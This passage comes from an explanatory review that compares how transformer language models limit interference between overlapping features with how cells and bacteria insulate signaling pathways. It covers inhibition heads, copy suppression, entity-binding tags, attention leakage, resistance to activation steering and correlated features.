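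In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) measured overlap directly in toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues. One network passed 20 features through a single layer with six dimensions. Another used three experts with two dimensions each and activated only one at a time. The single layer kept 10 features and the experts kept 8. In the network with experts, features could interfere only with others in the same expert.

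Part of this improvement came from storing fewer features. In larger toy networks with 100 features, splitting the same number of parameters among more experts reduced the number of features per dimension. Reducing interference didn't make these networks better at their task. The undivided network had the most superposition and also the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

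In 12 trained language models, Herbst and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of computer code, from only a few neurons. Classifiers that used a single neuron did better with neurons from experts than with neurons from ordinary feed-forward layers. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 1 billion active parameters per token, beat an ordinary model from the same family with 7 billion parameters. The advantage was largest in models that used the smallest fraction of their experts for each token.

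This evidence about interference is indirect. Neurons can be polysemantic without any interference, so cleaner neurons don't necessarily mean less of it. The test may also favor experts, because the researchers picked the best result from every layer and every expert, which gave the mixture models more chances to do well, and tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it.

In a language model, the experts and the router also share one residual stream, so interference could make the router choose the wrong expert. One could test this by adding a small amount of an unrelated feature to the stream and measuring how much the output changes, first with the router's choices fixed and then with the router free to change them. If the output changed much less with the choices fixed, misrouting would be part of the problem. Measuring the output change in a model of similar size without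 routing would show whether routing provides any protection overall.

### How GPT-2 avoids the repeated name

Inhibition is easier to see in a task where a model has to avoid one of two plausible answers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, as in "Mary and John were at the store, and John gave a drink to". The model could copy either name, but only "Mary" makes sense. It scored the correct name higher than the repeated one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences.

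The researchers traced most of this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has appeared before and record the position of its first appearance.
2. At the final "to", four inhibition heads read this record and add a signal to the residual stream.
3. Three name-mover heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence. The inhibition signal makes them attend less to "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

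To test the third step, they replaced only the signal from the inhibition heads to the name movers with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". One part of the signal identifies the name to avoid, and the other, which had the larger effect, identifies that name's position.

Inhibition is multiplicative here, as in the cell model. A head exponentiates its scores for earlier tokens to get weights, so subtracting from a token's score divides its weight relative to the others. Lowering the score of "John" by 2, for example, would divide its weight relative to that of "Mary" by e², or about 7.4.

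The parallel is weaker in two other ways. First, the yeast mating kinase Fus3 suppresses a competing response by marking Tec1 for destruction, whereas in GPT-2 the signal that suppresses "John" comes from the repetition of "John", not from the competing name. Second, "John" is in the sentence, so the circuit selects between two true signals and doesn't show that inhibition removes the false signals caused by overlapping directions.

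The inhibition also fails when its cue is ambiguous. When a sentence in the middle mentioned Mary again, both names were repeated, and GPT-2 preferred the wrong one 23 percent of the time. When that sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent.

The description of the circuit is incomplete. When the researchers kept only the 26 heads and replaced the others with their average outputs, the model retained 87 percent of its usual preference for the correct name. But when they removed all three name movers, the preference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. Removing some combinations of heads also affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

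### Later tests of the inhibition heads

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that an inhibition head sends most of its signal along one or two directions in the residual stream. They could make a name mover avoid either the first or the second name, whatever the names were, by moving one head's output along such a direction. Swapping these signals between matched sentences removed 97.5 percent of the model's preference for the correct name, but reversed its answer in only 35 percent of cases.

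They then gave GPT-2 a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and asked for the missing object. The inhibition heads were active here too, attending to the repeated objects. The researchers varied the signal along three inhibition directions and recorded which object the name mover attended to. Each position in the list had its own region of this three-dimensional space. With about ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. The model's accuracy also fell as lists grew longer.

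Setting the signal to a suitable region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent for three objects. For eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51 percent, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. The researchers had to use the correct answer to choose the region, so the model couldn't do this by itself. But the result suggests that inhibition has limited capacity, just like the features it acts on.

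*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examined how inhibition develops by testing successive training checkpoints of three Pythia models on the same name task. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name. At its worst, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 32 percent of the time, although its general ability to predict text was still improving. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, and replacing their outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name weakened the preference for the wrong name.

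At this point, the head that suppresses the repeated name most strongly in the finished model directed less than 1 percent of its attention to the second mention of the name. A thousand training steps later it directed 85 percent there, and the model had begun to recover. When the researchers put the finished head's weights into each early model, accuracy rose to between 69 and 89 percent across the three models. The change produced 35 to 68 percent of the total improvement in the models' preference for the correct name.

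The early models are like yeast mutants without a working inhibitor, and the transplant is like restoring the missing gene. The transplant is stronger evidence for inhibition than removing a head from a finished model, where other heads can compensate. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the suppressing head's output in the finished models with an average, accuracy stayed between 78 and 99 percent. Two GPT-2 models and OLMo-1B showed related changes during training, but Dahiya and Blondin don't claim that these models use the same circuit. Unlike the inhibition heads in GPT-2, which act by redirecting the name movers, the Pythia head lowers the name's score directly.

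### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues also found two heads in GPT-2 that lower the score of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers may predict "love" again because the word is already in the context. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

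They checked this in the head's weights and in its behavior. For 96 percent of the vocabulary, the head attends most to the token that the model is currently predicting. For 85 percent, the token it attends to is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, what remained accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions for web text.

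This is closer to negative feedback than to cross-pathway inhibition, because the head suppresses whichever copied token the model strongly predicts, correct or not. In the name task, it suppresses "Mary". If the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the head has less to suppress, so part of the lost preference comes back. The two suppressing heads account for 39 percent of the compensation when researchers remove the name movers. Copy suppression can therefore prevent overconfident copying without identifying the right answer.

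Later work supports parts of this account. One explanation that McDougall and colleagues proposed is that suppression develops to correct naive copying. The finding that copying appears before suppression in Pythia fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since something in the training data could also determine the order. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) reports copy suppression in small models trained to sort lists, but there the suppressing head works alongside the copying head and can't read its output, so it adjusts the result without responding to an earlier head's mistake.

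Researchers also disagree about how selective such heads are. Some have argued that they specifically suppress false statements in the prompt that conflict with what the model has learned. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports evidence that they may have limited ability to single out false statements, which would make them general suppressors of copying. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker signs of them in Pythia, but did not work out the mechanism in those models.

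None of these studies tested whether copy suppression reduces interference. Researchers could test this by adding a small false prediction for a token to the residual stream in two prompts, one that contains the token and one that does not. Copy suppression should reduce the false prediction only in the first prompt, because the second has no earlier copy of the token for the head to attend to. If so, copy suppression would not protect against interference that promotes tokens absent from the context.

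### Resistance to steering

All the inhibition described so far happens within one pass through the model. A model can also react to its own output, because it reads the words it has already written. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied a case that may combine both. They steered models toward topics unrelated to the question by adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model ran. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it toward body positions. It first wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant answer, although the steering was still on.

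Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8 percent, it restarted and the final attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models did this less than 1 percent of the time. There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering.

The researchers also identified 26 sparse autoencoder directions whose activity differed between answers that matched the question and answers that did not. Removing these directions lowered the restart rate by a quarter, from 7.4 to 5.5 percent. Removing random directions with similar activity did not reduce successful restarts. They first called the 26 directions off-topic detectors but later dropped the name, because about half were equally active or less active on mismatched answers. Removing only the directions that were more active on mismatched answers, or only those that were less active, had a similar effect.

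The restart looks more like a learned habit than inhibition. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer to continue, it restarted 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 percent under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, without any part of the model detecting the added direction. Training can strengthen the habit. A smaller model restarted more often after training on examples of self-correction, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

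The model's improvement after a restart is harder to explain. The researchers continued steering the model under three conditions and scored the relevance of the new text. It scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 when the model continued naturally after a restart. Relevant earlier text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the model's own correction being especially helpful context, or from something inside the model that counteracts the steering.

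Inhibition in the cell sense would make the same steering less effective inside the model. Researchers could test this by giving the model identical text, including the restart, at the same steering strength, and measuring how strongly later layers represent the off-topic feature with and without the 26 directions. If removing the directions made the feature stronger, the directions would be part of an inhibitory mechanism. If the feature did not change, they probably affect only whether the model writes a restart.

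## Does attention work like a cell's scaffolds and compartments?

Cells can also keep two signals from interfering by holding them in different places, such as separate compartments or a scaffold like Ste5. Transformers similarly give each token its own residual stream, and feed-forward layers process one token's stream at a time. If "mentions Paris" is active on the third token of a prompt, it can cause a false reading of "is in French" on that token, but it can't affect readouts on the fourth token unless an attention head copies information from the third token to the fourth. How well this separation prevents interference therefore depends on how selective the heads are.

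### Where to read and what to copy

A head uses separate weights to choose where to read and what to copy. To choose where to read, it computes a query vector from the current token i and a key vector from each token j up to that point. The inner product of the query and a key, divided by a constant, gives a score sᵢⱼ. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ).

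To choose what to copy, the head computes a value vector vⱼ from each token and averages these vectors using the weights. It then multiplies the average by an output matrix O and adds the result to the current token's stream:

xᵢ → xᵢ + O Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ.

A head can therefore attend to the right token but copy the wrong feature from it, or copy the right kind of feature from the wrong token.

The values carry only a small part of each stream. Merullo and colleagues explain that in GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions but each head works with 64. A head can't copy anything at right angles to the 64 dimensions it reads. A feature direction chosen at random would have about 8 percent of its squared length in those dimensions. A false signal can disturb another token only if it is on a token the head attends to and lies partly in the dimensions the head copies.

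### How much leaks from other tokens

A softmax never gives any token a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the right token's score is higher than every other token's by Δ, and the other n − 1 tokens have equal scores. The right token's weight is then

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1).

| Number of tokens | Weight with an advantage of 5 | Weight with an advantage of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 96% |
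| 100,000 | 0.1% | 18% |

In the scaffold model of Haney and colleagues, the active amount in the right pool is 1 + r/D times the amount in the wrong pool, where r is the deactivation rate and D is the exchange rate. In attention, the matching ratio is the right token's weight divided by that of any other token, which equals e^Δ, where Δ is the right token's score advantage. An advantage of 2.3 gives a ratio of 10, which the scaffold model reaches when the exchange rate is one ninth of the deactivation rate. Attention also has something like a built-in switch. Doubling the advantage from 5 to 10 squares the ratio, from 148 to about 22,000. Raising the Hill exponent from 1 to 2 similarly squares the cell's ratio for weak signals.

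The cell model has only two pools, but a prompt can have thousands of tokens that all leak at once. With 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 10 gives the right token just 1 percent of the weight. Each time the number of tokens grows tenfold, the right token needs another 2.3 points of advantage to keep the same weight.

The harm also depends on whether the errors from the other tokens cancel. With 1,000 tokens and an advantage of 5, the wrong tokens have 87 percent of the weight. If the right token has a feature at strength 1 and the others have false readings of 1 with random signs, the head copies a true signal of 0.13 and a typical error of 0.03. If all the false readings have the same sign, the error is 0.87. Attention can therefore tolerate much more stray weight when the errors are unrelated than when every token has the same one.

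### Do heads have private channels?

Once a head has copied something into a token's stream, every later layer can read it. Heads could still limit interference by using different directions for different messages. To measure this, Elhage and colleagues (2021) proposed a composition score,

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

Here W is the matrix that an earlier head uses to write, R is a matrix that a later head uses to read, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if the later head is sensitive to the directions in which the earlier head writes. For random orientations in d dimensions, C² averages 1/d.

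Merullo and colleagues found this score too noisy in GPT-2 small to reliably distinguish heads known to work together from random pairs. The pattern became much clearer when they split each head's matrix into 64 one-dimensional parts. For example, one part of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its connection to a name mover. Deleting only the highest-scoring part of one inhibition head usually reduced the name mover's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14 percent, although the deletion had little effect for one of the four heads. They found no such narrow channel in the case they examined of an earlier head changing a later head's keys, so these channels may not be the general rule.

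In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) calculated the score for every pair of heads in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Between 70 and 89 percent of pairs scored more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with about 5 percent in untrained models. Many scored below chance, which means the later head is unusually insensitive to what the earlier one writes. For connections through the values in GPT-2 small, 65 percent of pairs scored below chance and 25 percent above it. In two Pythia models whose training history is public, strong connections appeared in the first thousand steps, while below-chance pairs appeared later and became more common until the end of training.

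One would expect pairs like these if training were building insulation between heads, but scoring below chance removes little leakage from any one pair, because the chance level in GPT-2 small is already only about 0.04. The scores are computed from the weights alone, so they measure which connections are possible, not how much information passes through them on real text. Wang did not test whether the below-chance pairs prevent errors.

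Some channels are clearly shared. Wang looked for directions that many heads share and chose the two most related to a token's position. Deleting these two directions from the stream destroyed 82 to 96 percent of six models' ability to copy repeated sequences, while deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3 percent. Deleting the position-related directions also caused damage beyond copying. In Pythia-6.9B, the loss on ordinary text rose by 8.6, which means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 5,000. Many of this model's computations therefore depend on signals carried by two of its 4,096 dimensions.

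### Tags that bind attributes to entities

Selecting the right token is hardest when several tokens contain the right kind of information. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses prompts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. Both countries are true signals, so a model can't use a threshold to choose between them when answering a question about where Bob lives. It has to record which country goes with which person.

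Feng and Steinhardt found that LLaMA-30B does this with tags. The activations for "Bob" are roughly the sum of a vector for the name and a tag vector for the second pair, and the activations for "Thailand" also contain a tag for the second pair. To answer the question, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags without changing the names or countries. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the original text.

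| Tags swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Guessing between the two cities would give about 50 percent accuracy, so the near-zero scores mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Using random vectors of the same length instead of the tag difference left accuracy at 97 percent or higher. Moving the activations to different positions in the prompt also had little effect, so these tags don't simply encode where a word is.

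The tags work across tasks. In prompts with three people, the model answered 88 percent of questions correctly when the researchers replaced its tags with estimates from the same task. Accuracy was 80 percent with tags from a task about fruit and 31 percent, about chance, with random vectors. But tags can interfere with one another just as features can. When the researchers moved two tags close together, accuracy fell to about 50 percent. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method.

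### Pointers in stories about beliefs

In longer chains of reasoning, a model can move a tag between tokens before it moves the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama-3-70B answers questions about stories like this one: Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains? The model handles the question in four stages:

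1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and objects have tags that mark them as first or second.
2. By layers 33 to 38, each drink's token also contains the tags of the character and object that go with it.
3. The last token of the prompt matches the tags of Carla and the cup against those on the drinks. This retrieves the tag for "second drink", which the last token holds in layers 34 to 52.
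4. Between layers 52 and 56, a head uses this tag to find the second drink and copies "coffee".

To test the last two stages, the researchers wrote a second story with the characters and objects in reverse order and new drinks, so that the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the last token's activations from the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", the first drink in the first story, which is wrong in both stories. The activations in those layers therefore encoded the position of the answer but not the drink itself. A head can use this position without distinguishing every possible drink.

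### What happens when tags blur

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested longer lists of up to 20 statements such as "Ann loves pie". In nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, tags for the order of the statements worked well at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, they accounted for only about 20 percent of the models' answers after an intervention, and many other answers came from neighboring statements.

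The models compensate with two other signals. The first is the word in the question. To answer "What does Ann love?", a model can look for the food whose token also contains information about Ann. This doesn't work for "Who loves pie?", because "Ann" comes before "pie" and attention only copies forward, so the token for "Ann" can't contain information about the pie. In that case, the models use the second signal, a direct pointer to "Ann" retrieved in an earlier step.

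The researchers described the score of each possible answer as the sum of a broad peak for position and two sharp peaks for the other signals. This formula scored about 0.95 when compared with one small model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than a formula that treats all answers as equally likely.

The addition matters because a softmax turns sums of scores into products of weights. Suppose the position signal favors three neighboring statements equally, giving each a third of the weight. If the word in the question adds 3 to the score of one of them, its weight rises to 91 percent. Like coincidence detection in cells, this favors an answer supported by two imprecise signals over one supported by only one. But the signals weaken with distance. When filler text lengthened the prompt to about 10,000 tokens, the position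 signal for the first half of the list almost disappeared, except for the first statement.

The balance between the signals also depends on training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compared models trained only on text with models also trained on images. The text-only models mainly used position to match items in text, while the others mainly used content.

### Using the same directions for different tokens

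Because each token has its own stream, a model can store different values along the same directions on different tokens. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found good evidence of this in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They used statements about Alice's past and present beliefs, such as that she used to believe a cup was blue and now believes it is red. They searched for directions on the past color's token that controlled the model's answer about the past belief. On the present color's token, the same directions controlled the answer about the present belief at least 90 percent as well. Random directions had almost no effect.

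The model chooses between the two colors at the question. The stored values share directions, but the directions that select the past belief are nearly at right angles to those that select the present one, and changing one selection did not affect the other. In a scene with one real and one painted color, separate sets of attention heads also wrote the two colors to the output.

Separate tokens don't perfectly insulate information, though. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B scenes with two objects, each with one color in reality and another in a painting. When the prompt mentioned the first object again, the researchers could read the second object's colors from that token with accuracy only 7 percentage points lower than for the first object's colors. This gap disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The model seems to copy both sets of colors and rely on a later step to choose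 the right one.

### Depth as separation in time

In kinetic insulation, two signals use a shared part at different times. Layers run one after another, so a network could similarly use the same direction for one purpose in early layers and a different purpose in late ones. In the belief stories, the last token contains a pointer in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. But Prakash and colleagues did not show that the pointer and the answer use the same directions.

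The best evidence here comes from a small model. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained a 12-layer transformer to continue patterns. After an example like "cat dog cat", the right continuation of "sun moon" is "sun", while after "cat dog dog" it is "moon". In the first five layers, they could read from the activations which of the two new words came first in the pattern. In the last five, they could read which word was the answer. When they plotted all the layers on the same axes, the activations moved along an arc from the first arrangement to the second. The network seems to reuse part of its space by rotating information it no longer needs into the answer. This result comes from one narrow task and doesn't show that unrelated features take turns using the same space in a large model.

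Reusing a direction is harder in a transformer than in a cell because signals don't fade. A phosphatase switches off an active kinase, but *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that what a layer writes stays in the stream by default. A later layer has to subtract the old signal or outweigh it with larger ones. Outweighing may be common. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that the length of the stream's vector grows exponentially with depth in several models, along with a hypothesis that some components delete old information. Layers usually rescale the stream before reading it, so if its length doubled every ten layers, an early signal would have a quarter of its original influence after twenty. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests a design with an explicit erasing step, so that layers can remove outdated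 content rather than outweigh it.

A cell can also distinguish a brief signal from a sustained one, but a network's sequence of layers has no direct equivalent. If one layer writes a feature at strength 1, a later layer receives the same total as if ten layers had each written it at 0.1. Attention comes closer when it averages over tokens. A head that gives 1,000 tokens equal weight would read a feature present on one of them as 0.001 and a feature present on half of them as 0.5, so it would respond mainly to persistent signals.

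Even then, old tokens remain available, whereas a cell has to respond before its signal fades. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that the models it studied tend to collect the relevant statements when they reach a question, rather than updating a record after each change. If a story moves an apple from one box to another, the model can still read the outdated statement, so attention has to select the newer one.

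### Shared heads and misleading attention patterns

Attention heads are less specialized than the comparison with scaffolds suggests. Ste5 serves the mating pathway, but GPT-2's inhibition heads help with both names and lists of objects, and Merullo and colleagues found them active in ordinary web text wherever repetition should be avoided. One function can also be spread over many heads. Wang used the composition scores to sort GPT-2's heads into groups, and one group of 30 contained all five heads known to copy repeated sequences and two of the three name movers. Replacing the outputs of the whole group with averages destroyed 95 percent of the copying ability, compared with 61 percent when only the five known heads were replaced.

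Attention isn't necessary for binding, either. Li and Webb trained a network without attention on the pattern task. When they changed its activations as if the example had followed the other pattern, the network switched to that pattern's answer in all five training runs. A similar network also learned to use tags to bind attributes to entities. The training data mattered more. In transformers, the same intervention on the pattern task almost never worked when each word had kept the same role throughout training. But the network without attention also had a separate place for each token, because it received its few input tokens side by side. Attention can provide this separation for prompts of any length.

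Attention weights are also easy to misread because they don't show what information moves between tokens. In the belief stories, the last token of the prompt retrieves information from the same drink's token twice, first the drink's order tag and then the word. The attention weights would point to "coffee" both times. In Qwen, attention to one object's token could bring along the colors of another object. To find out what moved, researchers have to replace part of the activations and see how the answer changes, as in the experiments with tags. These tests can miss things too. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) warns that tags estimated by averaging may understate binding that is spread over several subspaces or changes form from layer to layer.

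## Does training choose which features overlap?

Attention can keep two features apart by leaving them on different tokens, but features on the same token share one residual stream and can interfere with each other when their directions overlap. Training influences which features overlap because an overlap raises the loss only on inputs where it makes the output worse. A network can therefore keep large overlaps between some features and small ones between others.

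### What an overlap costs

Suppose two features have to share one dimension. Each is active on 5 percent of inputs, always with a value of 1. The network can give them opposite directions, give them the same direction, or store only one of them. The table compares the expected squared error for two such pairs. The features in the first pair are active together on 0.01 percent of inputs, and those in the second on 4 percent.

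| Arrangement | Rarely active together | Usually active together |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| Same direction | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Only one feature stored | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the two features are stored in opposite directions, as in the earlier code h = f₁ − f₂, the readout fails only when both are active, with a squared error of 2. If they share a direction, the stored value shows how many features are active but not which. The best readout then gives each feature half of the total, which is exact when both are active. When only one is active, both read 0.5 and the squared error is 0.5. If only one feature is stored, the squared error is 1 whenever the other is active.

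Opposite directions are by far the best choice for the first pair. For the second pair they are the worst choice, worse even than dropping a feature. The average loss over the training data already depends on how often the features occur together, so training needs no separate signal for it.

The loss can also count errors in some features more heavily than in others. To measure how much room each feature gets, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use a quantity from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues:

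Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)², with the sum including i itself.

A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon scores 2/5. In 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 dimensions, the scores added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions, so a larger share for one feature leaves less for the others. Importance affected these shares in the five-feature network described earlier, where the two most important features took up all the dimensions when there was no sparsity. The 3,200 networks can't show this effect because all their features were equally important.

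### When overlap helps

Most toy models use features that are active independently, which is unrealistic for text. Prieto and colleagues instead used real words as features, so they knew every feature exactly and kept the correlations words have in ordinary writing. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. A network compressed this list into m numbers and rebuilt it with a ReLU and a bias.

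Each readout is again a signal plus cross-talk, but directions here need not have length one, so the signal for word i is ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ. If ‖wᵢ‖² is 0.5, the word's own signal supplies only half of the correct value, and cross-talk can supply the rest. In the "same direction" row of the table, each feature's direction has a squared length of 0.5, so when both features are active, each readout gets half its value from its own feature and half from the other.

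The same thing can happen with many features at once. Without a ReLU, the best network keeps the m directions along which the data vary most, as principal component analysis (PCA) does. If the data vary along only m directions, nothing is lost. Measured relative to each feature's average, the cross-talk then exactly equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, the part of the value missing from the feature's own signal. Real text also varies along other directions, which causes false readings. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of these, so the two methods can work together.

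Weight decay, a common training setting that penalizes large weights, favors helpful overlap. If the network relies on the ReLU to filter out cross-talk, each feature's direction needs a length of about one, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If it relies on correlations between features instead, they add up to only m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 with the ReLU and 1,000 with the correlations.

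The best arrangement depends on the number of dimensions available as well as on the correlations between features. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of dimensions on the same data, which had 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it used opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU. With twelve, every feature had its own dimension.

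The word network's reconstruction of "Beatles" shows how much one feature can depend on others. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network could barely reconstruct it. On real text, the network's output explained more than half of the variance in whether the word appeared, because words associated with the band supplied the missing signal. Cross-talk improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the test samples that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without it, the negative bias and ReLU suppressed the false signal.

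"Christmas" is common enough to have a stronger signal of its own, but when it appeared by itself, the network still reconstructed it as only 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "day" brought the value closer to 1. The network therefore reconstructs "Christmas" poorly when it appears in an unusual context.

### Clusters and circles

Helpful overlap leaves a visible pattern in the feature directions. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters, including ones for verbs, names and sports. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them.

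The months formed a circle in calendar order. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and PCA on the raw word data gives the same circle. A linear readout explained 98 percent of the months' variance, although no two of their directions were at right angles.

Other researchers had already found circles of months and weekdays in language models, along with clusters of related features. Correlations between features explain these patterns, which the toy models of independent features don't. The evidence that correlations produce them in language models is still mostly that the patterns look similar. Prieto and colleagues found both patterns in a small transformer, but they had trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is much closer to the bag-of-words task than to predicting the next token.

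Circles and maps can also form without any correlations. The same researchers trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities tended to occur together, but the network still learned a map. A linear readout fitted to some cities explained 98 percent of the variance in the coordinates of the others. When the researchers kept only the directions for the coordinates, the network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 22 percent. The cities were close together in the activations because the network was using their positions in its computation.

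A meaningful arrangement of features doesn't guarantee a good readout. Even words for which the network explained less than 30 percent of the variance were in sensible clusters. When a researcher finds a feature near related ones, its readout may still be little more than a guess from context.

### Incidental and structural interference

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference by their cause. Incidental interference occurs when unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might. Structural interference occurs when features share dimensions because of a real relationship, such as the order of the days of the week. They argue that researchers should try to undo incidental interference but preserve structural interference, because its geometry carries information that a list of separate directions leaves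 out.

Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors are 120 degrees apart in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. To find such groups, the researchers calculate F = WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature directions. Multiplying by F stretches any vector in the plane by 3/2 and any vector along the axis by 2. These factors are the eigenvalues of F, and the plane and the axis are its eigenspaces. A feature's "spectral measure" gives the share of its squared length in each eigenspace. Rock lies entirely in the plane and heads entirely on the axis, so they can't interfere with each other.

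The method analyzes all the features together, regardless of the order in which they are listed. Ivanov and colleagues also proved that if the room scores add up to the number of dimensions, every feature lies in a single eigenspace. They confirmed that this condition nearly holds in toy networks, but not in language models.

The weights alone can't show why features share a space. If the features for "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" pointed in opposite directions, they would have the same eigenvalue as the features for heads and tails. The regular pentagon formed from unrelated features. Two separate triangles of features at right angles to each other would also share an eigenvalue, so the spectral measure would put all six features in one group. The measure can identify features that might interfere, but we need other evidence to establish whether their overlap is incidental or structural.

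Structural interference is not always helpful. Heads and tails are closely related, but a coin never shows both, so neither can help reconstruct the other the way "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas".

### How bacteria keep related pathways apart

Evolution similarly shapes which proteins interact. Many bacteria have dozens of signaling pathways, each made of two proteins, a kinase that detects a signal and a regulator that produces the response after receiving a phosphate from the kinase. The pathways arose largely through gene duplication, so their proteins are similar and could easily react with the wrong partner.

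Skerker, Prasol and colleagues (2005), in *Two-Component Signal Transduction Pathways Regulating Growth and Cell Cycle Progression*, mixed purified kinases with every regulator from the same species. After an hour, the kinase EnvZ from the gut bacterium *E. coli* had passed phosphate to 11 of 32 regulators. After ten seconds, it had passed phosphate efficiently only to OmpR, its partner in living cells. They estimated that such kinases prefer their own partners by a factor of at least 1,000. To match that ratio, two features in a neural network would need an overlap of about 0.001. Random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically overlap by 0.02, which gives a ratio of 50.

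Some kinases normally act on two regulators. CheA, which helps control swimming, passed phosphate quickly to both of its known partners and to no other regulator. Skerker and colleagues therefore distinguish harmful crosstalk from useful cross-regulation partly by how fast the phosphate is transferred.

EnvZ's preference for its partner is strong but easily lost. In *Marginal specificity in protein interactions constrains evolution of a paralogous family*, Ghose, Przydzial and colleagues (2023) tested all 1,140 single amino acid changes in the part of EnvZ that recognizes its partner. Of these, 256 increased crosstalk to at least one of two closely related pathways more than fivefold, but few or none caused substantial crosstalk to a more distant pathway. Normal cells would probably have less crosstalk, because the test cells made extra EnvZ and lacked the rival kinases, which can remove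 misplaced phosphates.

Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection works against such changes. These changes were rarer than other changes in species that have both related pathways, and somewhat more common in species that have lost one. The researchers also took EnvZ copies from four species that had lost both pathways and put them into *E. coli*. At least one copy from each species activated a rival regulator.

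Yet selection hasn't made EnvZ as specific as it could be, since many single changes reduced crosstalk further without weakening OmpR's response. Ghose and colleagues conclude that evolution reduced the crosstalk only until it stopped affecting fitness. Training should behave similarly, because an overlap that doesn't raise the loss creates no pressure to remove it.

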